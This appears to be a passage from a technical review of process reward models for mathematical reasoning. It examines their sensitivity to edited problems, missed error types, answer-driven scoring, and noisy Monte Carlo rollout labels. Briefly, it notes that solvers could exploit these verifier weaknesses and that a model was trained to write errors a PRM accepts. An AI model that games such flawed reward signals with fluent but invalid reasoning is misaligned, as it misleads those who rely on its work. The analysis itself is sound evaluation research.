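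A solution about Jeff's walk is at least as wrong for the rope problem as it is for the 8-mile problem. Yet Qwen's PRM lowers a solution's score by 0.85 on average when the question's numbers change and by only 0.32 when the whole question does. One possible reason is that the 8-mile problem contains a number that conflicts with the solution, whereas the rope problem has no walking distance to compare with Jeff's 3 miles. Another is that the PRM's training data probably contained few solutions to unrelated problems, so the PRM never learned to score them.

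The published text and table on swapped questions conflict most for Skywork. The text describes a peak near −0.8, but the table's average change of −0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25 mean that at most 15% of the scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. Qwen's results are easier to reconcile, because an average of −0.32 could come from many unchanged scores and a minority of large falls. In both the text and the table, Qwen's PRM reacts much less to a swapped question than to changed numbers.

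There is a similar conflict over invented assumptions. According to a figure caption, Qwen's PRM misses them, but the average score it gives falls by 0.78. The text describes two groups of solutions, one whose scores fall by about 1 and another whose scores hardly change. If every solution belonged to one of these groups, the PRM would have caught about 78% of the invented assumptions.

Skywork's small drop of 0.15 for the same edit is not necessarily a failure, because Skywork's result is the score of the last step. If the later steps ignore the invented assumption, the answer is still right and that score should stay high. Qwen's result is the lowest step score, so a single bad assumption can lower it.

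That excuse doesn't apply when the numbers change, because the old answer will rarely fit the new problem. Even then, the two PRMs are hard to compare, because Tiwari and colleagues don't report Skywork's average score before the edit. Qwen's average fell by 0.85, so it must have started at 0.85 or higher, since scores cannot go below 0. If Skywork's average started at 0.50, its fall of 0.45 would have left it at 0.05.

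### Does a PRM need the question?

Removing the question had little effect on Qwen's scores. Xu, Dong and colleagues had found something similar a year earlier with other models (*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, 2025). They tested three PRMs (Skywork's 1.5B and 7B models and RLHFlow's 8B Llama model) and an outcome reward model based on the same Llama model. For the PRMs, they used the last step's score.

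In their first experiment, a small Qwen model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and Skywork's smaller PRM scored them before and after each edit to the question. The researchers measured how much the scores changed, ignoring the direction. Removing the question changed the scores least. Swapping it for another question changed them more, and replacing its numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on the school-level problems of GSM8K. Like Qwen's PRM, Skywork's therefore reacted more to wrong numbers than to a wrong question.

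Xu and colleagues also deleted parts of the solutions and found that scores changed most when only the final answer remained. They take this as a sign that reward models depend on complete, familiar patterns of reasoning. But a PRM is supposed to judge the steps, so its score should change when most of them are gone.

The researchers then tested whether the edits affected best-of-N. The PRM received the edited input, but the selected solution still had to answer the original problem. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics collections. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions for the Skywork PRMs, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote those for the other PRMs.

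| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork-7B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama PRM, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama outcome model, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

The published average for Skywork-7B with swapped questions is 64.7%, but the four results behind it average 64.5%.

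Xu and colleagues stress that removing the question lowers accuracy with Skywork-1.5B by only 0.4 percentage points. But this PRM had raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, so it lost about a fifth of its benefit. Skywork-7B lost about 7% and the Llama PRM 23%. Differences of a few tenths of a point may also be due to chance. On MATH500, when choosing among eight solutions, Skywork-1.5B did better without the question (86.4%) than with it (84.6%).

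A PRM can score solutions without seeing the question because they usually repeat the information needed to check them. For example, "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, so he walks 6 miles per day" contains everything needed to check the sum. In best-of-N, all the candidates also address the same problem, and many of the wrong ones contain an algebra or arithmetic error that is visible without the question. The question is essential only when a solution misreads it or answers a different one.

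A PRM can therefore do well without the question and still use it when it is there. If the PRMs ignored the question, swapping it for another would not have changed their selections. With swapped questions, however, Skywork-7B lost almost all its benefit, and the Llama PRM's selections were less accurate than answers taken without any selection.

Removing the question lowered Skywork-7B's average score by 0.20 in PRM-BiasBench, but lowered its best-of-16 accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points in the other study. Both results can be true, because if every candidate's score falls by the same amount, the highest-scoring candidate stays the same. Swapping the question also lowered the average score by 0.20 in PRM-BiasBench, but it reduced best-of-16 accuracy far more than removing the question did. That would make sense if removing the question lowers all scores about equally, while swapping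 it lowers some much more than others.

### Contradictions, misplaced rules and missing premises

Editing the problem doesn't show which invalid steps a PRM catches when the problem is intact. Four of PRMBench's categories help to answer this, and the discount problem can illustrate three of them. A contradiction would be writing 0.8p = 40 and later using 0.7p = 40. The false reversal uses a rule from the wrong field, since the rule works for fixed amounts but not for percentages. A subtly altered statement might be "the discount is 20% of the sale price", which would be correct if "sale" were replaced with "original".

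Suppose the problem also limits the discount to $8. A solution that writes 0.8p = 40 and p = 50 is now missing a premise, because it leaves out this limit. Its algebra is correct, but a $50 shirt would sell for $42, and the correct original price is $48.

The table gives Song and colleagues' results for the four categories. The first two columns of figures are PRMScores, and the others show how many of the wrong steps each model rejected.

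| Type of error | Open PRMs, average | Humans | Qwen-PRM-7B | Qwen-PRM-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 58.1 | 85.0 | 37.6% | 54.5% | 74.3% |
| Rule from the wrong field | 56.3 | 81.3 | 39.1% | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| Missing premise | 54.4 | 81.6 | 18.1% | 24.1% | 34.7% |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 82.1 | 37.3% | 44.3% | 39.3% |

The open PRMs have their lowest average on missing premises, but the averages are a poor guide to difficulty because a PRM that accepted every step would also score lowest there. It would score 44.5 on missing premises, 45.3 on altered statements, 46.4 on misplaced rules and 47.0 on contradictions. The open PRMs average 9.9 points above this baseline on both missing premises and misplaced rules. The detailed results also list lower scores for the two Skywork models, which would reduce the averages to 50.9 for missing premises and 55.3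 for altered statements.

Both Qwen PRMs and GPT-4o reject at most about half as many missing-premise steps as contradictions. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so the difficulty of catching missing premises isn't specific to how developers train PRMs.

Fluent but invalid inferences likely pass because the error is an omission, which leaves no visible mistake in the text. In an example published by Song and colleagues, the problem is to solve (√(x − 3))² = 5. The faulty solution rewrites this as |x − 3| = 5 and finds x = 8 and x = −2. The algebra is correct from the second equation onwards, but x = −2 would require the square root of −5, so only x = 8 is a solution. To catch the error, a PRM has to supply the missing condition, x ≥ 3, or substitute −2 into the original equation.

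When a solution contradicts itself, both conflicting statements appear in the text. In the published example, the solution first derives x² = x + 1 and later uses x² = x − 1. But GPT-4o, which wrote the errors, began the faulty step with "Incorrectly substitute", so a PRM could reject the step because of the word "incorrectly" without comparing the two equations. If many of the planted contradictions contain such wording, the rejection rates overstate how well PRMs detect contradictions.

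When Song and colleagues counted only the first wrong step, Qwen-PRM-7B rejected just 17.7% of missing-premise errors, compared with 42.0% to 46.9% for the other three types. This suggests that the low rates for missing premises are not only due to how PRMBench labels later steps. It labels some of them as wrong because they build on the omission, even if they follow correctly from the line before, and a PRM that judges each step by the previous line would accept them.

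Error position doesn't explain the difference either. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, catch later errors more often. Missing-premise errors start early, at step 6.2 on average, and contradictions at step 9.1. But misplaced rules start almost as early, at step 6.8, and Qwen-PRM-7B rejects more than twice as many of them.

Newer models are closer to human performance but still have this weakness. The 14-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues scores 76.1 on contradictions, 75.4 on misplaced rules, 75.2 on altered statements and 65.9 on missing premises. For each step, it writes an analysis that includes a check of whether the step still serves the original problem. This check should help most with missing premises, yet the model scores lowest on them.

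Missing premises are easier to catch in some subjects than in others. In Song and colleagues' biology, chemistry and physics problems, Qwen-PRM-72B scored between 72.9 and 75.5 on missing premises, compared with 60.3 in mathematics. In physics, it scored slightly higher on missing premises than on contradictions. The larger share of wrong steps in these subjects doesn't explain the higher scores, because it lowers the score a model would get by accepting every step to about 39. Perhaps GPT-4o more often turned an omitted condition into an openly false statement in these subjects, or the conditions were more familiar.

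### When the rule itself is wrong

To catch a misplaced rule or an altered statement, a PRM must know the mathematics as well as compare lines. Song and colleagues' main example of an altered statement concerns the mean value theorem, which guarantees that a smooth curve has a point between its two ends where the slope equals the average slope. A function with three coordinates has such a point for each coordinate, but the three points usually differ.

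The problem asks for a proof of a false claim, that one point works for all three coordinates. The original solution gives a counterexample, the function (sin r, cos r, r) between 0 and π. The first coordinate requires a point where the cosine is 0, which must be π/2. The second requires a point where the sine is 2/π, or about 0.64, but the sine of π/2 is 1.

The altered solution includes the claim that the theorem "can be extended to vector-valued functions" and completes the proof in a few tidy lines. Its notation is correct, and each line follows from the one before if the false theorem is accepted. The conclusion is what the problem asked for, so comparing the solution with the problem would make it look better.

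GPT-4o has little advantage over Qwen-PRM-7B on errors of this type. It rejects about twice as many contradictions but almost the same share of altered statements, 39.3% compared with 37.3%. GPT-4o also generated these errors, so it may have judged some of them correct.

The category of misplaced rules is less distinct than its name suggests. In the published example, the solution cites a "property of cubic roots" to replace x³ with the cube root of x. No field of mathematics has this rule, since the two are equal only when x is −1, 0 or 1. A PRM can reject the step just because the equation is false. The false reversal would be a stricter test because its rule is correct in another setting.

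None of the PRMBench errors was written to fool a particular PRM, so these rates may understate how often PRMs accept errors designed to fool them. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a model to write such errors by rewarding it for each wrong step the PRM accepted.

### Are PRMs fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues find that harmless rewording barely changes the scores, whereas damage to the logic lowers them inconsistently, a contrast they call the "fluency-logic dissociation". The two PRMs also miss different kinds of damage. In their discussion, they write that these results could indicate that PRMs mainly detect the style of reasoning, but they make this claim more firmly in the abstract and conclusion.

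The strong form of the claim is that a score depends on how well a solution reads. The changed-numbers edit tests this directly because it alters only the problem, leaving the solution's wording and therefore its fluency unchanged. A pure fluency detector would give the solution the same score as before, but the average score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork.

The harmless edits also count against the strong claim that PRMs mainly score fluency. If that were true, rewording, padding and shortening should have moved the scores more than changes to the mathematics did, but they moved the averages by at most 0.04. A preference for certain wording can still emerge under training, as it did with Skywork's smaller PRM, but one model's weakness does not show that PRMs mainly measure style.

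The contrast between fluency detectors and reasoning verifiers would lose most of its meaning if fluency included having numbers that match the problem, because checking those numbers is part of checking the reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues could reply that they mean fluency in this wider sense, which would make a solution with the wrong numbers less fluent even if it read just as smoothly.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* describes the problem as a tendency to reward "fluency and local plausibility" more than correctness. Local plausibility fits the evidence better than fluency does. The evidence still supports a weaker claim than Tiwari and colleagues': PRMs are better at checking whether a step agrees with the text around it than whether it depends on the problem in the right way.

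Qwen's PRMs provide the best support. The 7-billion-parameter version reacts strongly to a number that conflicts with the problem, but much less to an unrelated problem and hardly at all when the problem is missing. Both versions catch contradictions at least twice as often as missing premises. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs catch late errors more easily, which also fits, since a late error has more earlier lines to conflict with.

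The case is weaker for other PRMs. The published results for swapped questions conflict for Skywork-7B, and if the text is right, the model reacts more strongly to an unrelated problem than to changed numbers. Swapping the questions also hurt best-of-N results with the Skywork and Llama PRMs, which shows that they do use the problem. Qwen's larger PRM handled missing premises well in the sciences, so the weakness may be partly specific to mathematics.

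In the discount problem with the $8 limit, a PRM with this weakness would probably reject 0.8p = 45, because the problem gives the sale price as 40. But it might score 0.8p = 40 as highly as it did without the limit.

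## Are steps scored by whether the final answer is likely to be right?

Some PRMs approve wrong steps more readily when the solution ends in the right answer, but others hardly do. In the discount problem, for example, the lucky 50 is a false step that almost always leads to the right answer. A PRM that predicts the outcome would approve this step and give low scores only to solutions heading towards 48, so it would in effect be an outcome reward model.

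Outcome reward models have always had this weakness. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their model's labels misgraded solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. An ordinary PRM differs in that, until the last line, it can only estimate whether a right answer is still likely.

### Errors behind right answers

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Qwen's PRMs, measured how often each PRM found the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Their averages weight the four problem collections equally, although GSM8K supplies only seven of the cases. In the last column of the table, every case has equal weight.

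| PRM | Average of the four collections | Share of all 521 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B trained on Math-Shepherd's labels | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B, the original | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Skywork-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Skywork-7B's average depends heavily on GSM8K, where it found four of the seven errors. In many of the cases it got wrong, it probably flagged a correct step rather than approving the error, since it accepts only 41.9% of the error-free solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepts 95.0% of those solutions, which suggests that it fails mostly by approving errors.

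These low rates don't prove that a right final answer makes a PRM overlook the error, because a PRM that misses most errors will miss these too. A fairer test compares them with the detection rates for errors in solutions that end in a wrong answer. Subtracting the 521 cases from the full ProcessBench results gives those rates. Each cell in the table shows the rate for solutions with right answers first, then the rate for solutions with wrong answers.

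| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B trained on Math-Shepherd's labels | 10% / 21% | 4% / 8% | 1% / 5% |
| Skywork-7B | 27% / 47% | 14% / 19% | 13% / 14% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 13% / 19% | 14% / 15% | 15% / 14% |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | 50% / 48% | 32% / 37% | 28% / 31% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 68% / 68% | 48% / 58% | 56% / 55% |
| Qwen-PRM-72B | 77% / 74% | 63% / 70% | 64% / 65% |

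The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels finds errors at least about twice as often when the final answer is wrong as when it is right. Skywork-7B shows a large gap between the two cases on MATH but almost none on Omni-MATH. The original Math-Shepherd-7B misses most errors in both cases, so its low detection rate is mainly a general weakness.

For the last three models in the table, whether the final answer is right makes little difference except on OlympiadBench, where all three do worse on errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Those errors may be harder to spot. That can't fully explain the gap in the first row, because the PRM trained on human labels started from the same Qwen model and has no comparable gap. The training labels are a more likely cause, since rollout labeling counts a step as good if a solver can still reach the right answer from it. The evidence is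 weak, though, because the first model found only 19 of the 521 errors.

### Low scores on the last line

Zhang and colleagues also recorded which step each PRM scored lowest in solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. For four PRMs, more than 40% of the lowest scores were on the final step, which usually states the answer. These were Math-Shepherd-7B, Skywork-7B and two versions of EurusPRM, which derives its step scores from a model trained on labels for whole solutions. The share was much smaller for Qwen's own PRMs.

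When a solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores, the lowest step score affects it most. If that lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, it would fall on the last step of a seven-step solution 14% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude from how often it falls on the last step that these PRMs have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome.

Accurate value estimates would produce much the same pattern. The chance of success falls to zero on the last line of a solution with a wrong answer, because the solver can no longer correct itself, and is highest on the last line of a solution with a right answer. The lowest score would therefore fall on the last line about as often as the answer is wrong. A majority vote over eight solutions was right for 66.2% of the problems in this study, so more than a third of the individual solutions were probably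 wrong. If the lowest score falls on the last line in somewhat more than 40% of solutions, that is close to what a good value model would give.

The position of the lowest score also doesn't measure how low that score is. A solution with six steps at 0.98 and a last line at 0.97 counts the same as one that drops to 0.05 at the end.

In the trigonometry example from PRMBench, Math-Shepherd-7B's score drops sharply at the final answer. After its detour through the sum of sines, which it miscalculates as √2 instead of about 1.31, the solution simply states the correct answer, 1/8. In Song and colleagues' published results, the model gave the six steps of the detour between 72 and 79 out of 100, barely less than the correct steps before them. It gave the answer line 35.8, the lowest score in the solution.

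This fits the description of a PRM that doesn't mark down wrong steps and gives low scores only at the end. But the answer was right, so a PRM that predicted outcomes well would have scored that line highly. The line presents 1/8 as a conclusion although nothing before it yields that number, and the PRM may have scored it low for that reason.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe a related failure in a PRM trained to rank steps by Q-value. In two published cases, it could still give high scores after a fatal error. They attribute this to training that links steps to the final outcome only indirectly. They chose the cases to illustrate the advantages of their own reward model, so the cases don't show how common the failure is.

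One comparison suggests that PRMs can differ little from outcome reward models, which are built to score whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen cut off each ProcessBench solution after every step and scored the partial solutions with their 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model. It located errors with an average F1 of 38.9, compared with 31.5 for the PRM Math-Shepherd-7B and 26.6 for the PRM RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B. The outcome model is about ten times larger, which may explain its lead.

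### Why best-of-N hides the fault

Best-of-N tests check only the final answer, so they can favor a PRM that overlooks errors. Suppose a solver writes eight solutions to a hard problem. Two reach the right answer through a mistake, and the other six reach wrong answers. A PRM that recognizes likely answers picks one of the two and gets full credit. A PRM that judges validity perfectly gives all eight a low score, and if it then has to choose at random, it picks a right answer only a quarter of the time.

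Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of reversal between a PRM trained on their own rollouts and one trained on human labels. The rollout-trained PRM had a higher average accuracy in best-of-8 (65.9% against 64.9%) but a lower F1 on ProcessBench (40.1 against 56.5).

PRMBench and best-of-8 results have a rank correlation of −0.05, and Math-Shepherd-7B is narrowly ahead of Qwen-PRM-7B in best-of-8, which suggests the same conclusion. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMs are poor at detecting false positives, a weakness that solvers could exploit.

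A correlation near zero does not mean that the two abilities conflict, especially when the best-of-8 results have a standard deviation of only 0.81, compared with 6.40 for the PRMScores. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the narrow range of best-of-8 results. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 88.0% of the problems, so a perfect selector would have beaten the best PRM by 13 points.

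A larger set of results from Zhang and colleagues is more favorable to best-of-8. They report best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench F1 for eleven PRMs. Excluding ties, the PRM with the higher best-of-8 accuracy is also better at finding errors in 38 of 51 pairs. But Qwen's two released PRMs lead on both tests and account for much of this agreement. Without them, the rankings agree in only 19 of 32 pairs, little better than chance. Best-of-8 can identify a PRM that is much better than the rest, but it is a poor guide to how well the others detect errors.

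Other tests can reward answer checking in the same way. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models look for errors in 237 solutions to hard physics questions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844 without seeing the correct answers. A rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer is wrong would have scored 0.888, even though it would miss every error in solutions with right answers.

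Telling the models the correct answer raised their detection of errors by 30 percentage points in solutions with a wrong final answer. In solutions with a right final answer, detection did not improve and may have fallen.

Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. In 177 cases, the model had previously located the first error exactly. The models passed the solution in 98 of these cases when misled this way, but in only two when given the true answer. PRMs normally receive no such hint, so these figures don't carry over to them, but they show how strongly an apparently right answer can affect judgments of the steps leading to it.

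### How often do right answers rest on wrong steps?

Published estimates of how often solutions with right answers contain an error range from almost never to more than half. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the most careful human labelling. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. At least three experts had to agree on the first error, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because they did not reach this agreement within five attempts. The table shows how many of the solutions with right answers contained an error.

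| Collection | Right answers checked | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

The share rose with difficulty for every solver, and no solver was notably worse than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise when people checked solutions that reached the right answer, all from one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

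By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 for all the models they tested. They attribute this to mathematics problems having so many possible answers that a solver will seldom hit the right one by luck.

Choosing the better of two responses, by contrast, has only two possible answers, so a solver that guesses is right half the time. In that task, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed reasons, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

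One study finds errors behind 18.8% of right answers, and the other finds almost none. Problem difficulty can't explain the gap, because both used problems from MATH. The studies did use different solvers and grading methods. In ProcessBench, experts inspected each step and counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference solution. A grader that sees the answers match may check the steps less carefully, as the models in the physics study appear to have done.

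The argument about luck also covers only some cases. A solution that contains a mistake can reach the right answer without luck, however many possible answers there are, if a later line corrects the mistake or nothing later depends on it.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, count only solutions with very poor reasoning. They gave 150 hard problems to 14 models and collected 996 right answers, of which 66, or 6.6%, scored 3 or less out of 10 for their reasoning. The researchers call these "lucky guesses". The score does not come from a PRM. Gemini 3 Pro judged each step, and a formula combined the results:

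score = 10 × (share of valid steps) − length penalty − early-error penalty

The length penalty is at most 3 points, and a solution loses all 3 once it is about 50% longer than the reference. The early-error penalty is at most 5 points and gets smaller the later the first error occurs.

Suppose only the first step of a ten-step solution is wrong, and the reference solution has five steps. The solution scores 9 − 3 − 5 = 1 and counts as a lucky guess, even if the solver corrected the mistake immediately. If the reference also had ten steps, the same solution would score 4 and would not count as a lucky guess. The 6.6% therefore includes some solutions partly because they are long and leaves out many that have one or two errors, so it does not measure the share of right answers that contain a wrong step.

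In the physics study, the share of solutions counted as flawed depends heavily on the grading rule. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 154 solutions with right answers, and 24 of these (15.6%) contained a false step. In eight of the 24, the solver had repaired the error or made it in an attempt that it abandoned. Seven had errors in side claims, and seven had miscalculations that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two solutions (1.3% of the 154) lacked a valid argument for the answer.

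In one of those two, the question was whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The solver argued that the amplitude decreases and answered "down", which was right only because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency.

The rate for the same 154 solutions is therefore 16% if every false step counts, or 1% if only false steps that the argument needs count. Even the 16% is uncertain, because Yeadon and colleagues combined the judgments of physicists and AI reviewers, and the two groups agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time.

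Automatic grading can also raise the estimated share of right answers with flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) counts a right answer as flawed if its reasoning score is below 0.8. By that standard, 55.4% of the right answers to GSM8K problems from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were flawed. ProcessBench's experts put the figure for GSM8K at 3.5%. Both figures are for GSM8K problems, and ProcessBench also includes answers from small models, so most of the difference probably comes from the grading.

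*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) picked 32 questions on which every right answer from a baseline model rested on flawed reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5-thinking used flawed reasoning for 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini did so for 12 of its 25. Stronger models can make such errors too, but because the questions were selected for the baseline model's flawed reasoning, these results don't measure how often stronger models make them on ordinary problems.

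If many of the errors in the 521 ProcessBench cases were harmless, as in the physics study, a PRM that missed them would often do little damage. We can't tell from ProcessBench whether they were, because it marks where the first error is but not whether the answer depends on it.

### When a likely right answer is enough

A search program can sensibly choose which unfinished solutions to continue by their chance of reaching the right answer. Keeping the lucky 50 instead of the equation 0.8p = 40 doesn't hurt the search, because both steps are equally likely to lead to the right answer. A PRM used for search therefore isn't making a mistake when it scores them equally.

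Zhang and colleagues partly accept this defence. For PRMs trained on rollouts, they recommend using the last step's score in best-of-N, because it takes the whole solution into account. In their tests it worked significantly better than the minimum or the product of the step scores. For PRMs trained on labels from people or a judging model, it worked worse. They add that relying on the last step's score departs from a PRM's original purpose.

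The defence holds only if the estimates are accurate, and a PRM can overlook errors without estimating accurately. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 tests, Math-Shepherd-7B averaged 64.2% and Skywork-7B 64.8%, both below the 66.2% from a majority vote, which needs no PRM. Only Qwen's two released PRMs beat the vote, with 67.6% and 69.3%, and they were also the best at finding errors. But in Song and colleagues' comparison, every PRM listed beat the majority vote by at least 16 points. Whether a PRM's estimates are good enough therefore depends on the solver and the problems as well as the PRM.

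The answer must also be hard to guess. On a true-or-false question, a solver that ignores its own reasoning and guesses is right half the time, so even a nonsensical step has a value of about 0.5. This makes the gap in value between good and bad steps much smaller than on a problem with many possible answers.

Finally, scoring steps by whether the final answer is likely to be right is suitable only when the answer is all that matters. In a proof, the steps are the result, and there may be no separate answer to predict. Lightman and colleagues expected easily checked answers to become less common as models move on to more complex subjects.

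The same condition fails when developers use the scores to repair solutions or choose training examples. A repair that starts at the last line leaves the original mistake in place, and training on an example like the lucky 50 teaches the next model false reasoning.

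## What do labels from Monte Carlo rollouts teach a model to overrate?

Rollout labels teach a PRM to score a step highly if some model can still reach the right answer from it. Restatements, errors that the model tends to repair, and errors that don't affect the answer all meet that test. The labels also mark many correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

### From rollouts to labels

The standard procedure comes from *Math-Shepherd*. It needs problems with known answers, but nobody has to read the solutions.

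1. A model writes a solution, and a program cuts it into steps.
2. For each step, a model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to that step. It writes N continuations, each with a final answer.
3. The program compares these answers with the known one and counts the matches, c.
4. The count becomes the step's label, in one of two forms:

soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

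*Math-Shepherd* used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, as its completer to write eight continuations from each step. If three of the eight continuations from "0.8p = 40" end in the correct answer, 50, the step's soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is 1.

The usual training loss is lowest when the PRM gives steps it can't distinguish the average of their labels as a score. If 83% of those steps have a positive label, the PRM learns to score them about 0.83, even if every step is wrong.

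Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number with OmegaPRM, which searches only for the first error. Given a solution with a wrong answer, the completer starts from the middle. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the program treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise it searches the first half. Finding the error among 16 pieces takes about four rounds of eight continuations, or 32 instead of 128.

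Luo and colleagues count the solution so far as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, "regardless of false positives". A false positive can mislabel more steps in their binary search than in step-by-step labelling. If the completer repairs an error in the first half, the search moves on to the second half and never returns, so every step in the first half counts as correct.

### What the labels can't distinguish

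Suppose each continuation from a step succeeds with probability q, the step's value for that completer. A hard label is positive if at least one of the eight continuations succeeds, so its chance of being positive follows the formula for repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − q)^8

The table applies this formula to four steps. The success rates are invented for illustration. A step's average soft label is simply q.

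| Step | Valid? | q | Chance of a positive hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement, on a problem the completer solves half the time | Yes | 0.50 | 99.6% |
| Error that the completer repairs one time in five | No | 0.20 | 83% |
| Correct step on a very hard problem | Yes | 0.05 | 34% |
| The lucky 50 from the discount problem | No | 0.95 | Over 99.9% |

A restatement leaves the solution's chance of success, q, unchanged. A useful step that raised q from 0.50 to 0.95 would get the same hard label as the restatement almost every time. Soft labels separate these two steps, but they mislead across problems. A restatement on an easy problem might get 0.90, while a breakthrough that raises q from 0.05 to 0.40 on a hard problem gets only 0.40.

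With eight rollouts, a positive hard label becomes more likely than a negative one once q exceeds about 0.083. Even a nonsensical step on a true-or-false question would get a positive label 99.6% of the time, because its q is about 0.5.

Sampling more continuations makes a positive hard label more likely, whether or not the step is correct. With 16 continuations instead of eight, the chance rises from 34% to 56% for the correct step on the hard problem and from 83% to 97% for the repairable error. With enough continuations, every error that the completer can repair gets a positive label. *Math-Shepherd* reports that hard labels on 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps were 86% accurate with four continuations, but that accuracy fell with larger numbers because false positives increased.

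A stronger completer involves the same trade-off, since it leads to fewer mislabeled correct steps but more mislabeled errors. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time from the correct step and repairs the error half the time. Both steps then get a positive label more than 99% of the time.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, labelled ProcessBench solutions with four open completers and checked whether the labels placed the first error too early or too late. The labels were too early mostly on problems the completer could seldom solve. Late labels were more common on easy problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is good at repairing mistakes, but were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems for Llama-3.1-8B.

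On problems the completers usually solved, the misplaced labels tended to fall shortly after the true error. In the discount problem, this would happen if the completer often recovered from "p = 48" but not from "so two shirts cost 96". The false reversal would then count as correct and the doubling as the first error. A PRM trained on many such labels would learn to approve the step that introduces an error and penalize the steps that follow from it.

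On very easy problems, the completer succeeds from almost any step, so every step gets the same label. On problems far beyond the completer, every step gets a zero. Luo and colleagues therefore removed questions that were too easy or too hard for their model before collecting labels.

### How often are the labels wrong?

The 86% accuracy in *Math-Shepherd* is hard to judge without knowing how many of the 160 steps were correct. If 86% were, labelling every step as correct would have given the same accuracy.

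Later measurements show lower agreement with human labels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human labels on a test set from PRM800K, using seven Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters as completers. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The 32-billion-parameter model reached only 63.1%, so using a larger completer did not fix the disagreement.

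The published F1 scores give some idea of which mistakes these were. They appear to measure how well the labels identify wrong steps. If so, and if all seven completers labelled the same steps, rollouts from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed more than half of the wrong steps. Under the same assumptions, rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest mathematics model, passed at most a third of the wrong steps but rejected more than a third of the correct ones. The formula predicts this trade-off if the larger model repairs more errors.

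Ding and colleagues count a label set as clean only if it marks the first error in the right place, or marks no error in an error-free solution. By that standard, 51.8% of the label sets from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 56.2% of those from Llama-3.1-8B were wrong. These figures are for whole solutions, and the share of individual labels that are wrong could be much lower. For example, if each label has an independent 13% chance of being wrong, about half of the solutions with five steps up to and including the error will fail the test.

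Outside mathematics, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a lower label error rate for reasoning about how to write software tests. People checked 450 rollout labels and corrected 46 (10.2%). But the existing labels may have influenced their judgment, and these labels depended on how a step's success rate compared with that of the text before it.

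### Hard labels, soft labels and thresholds

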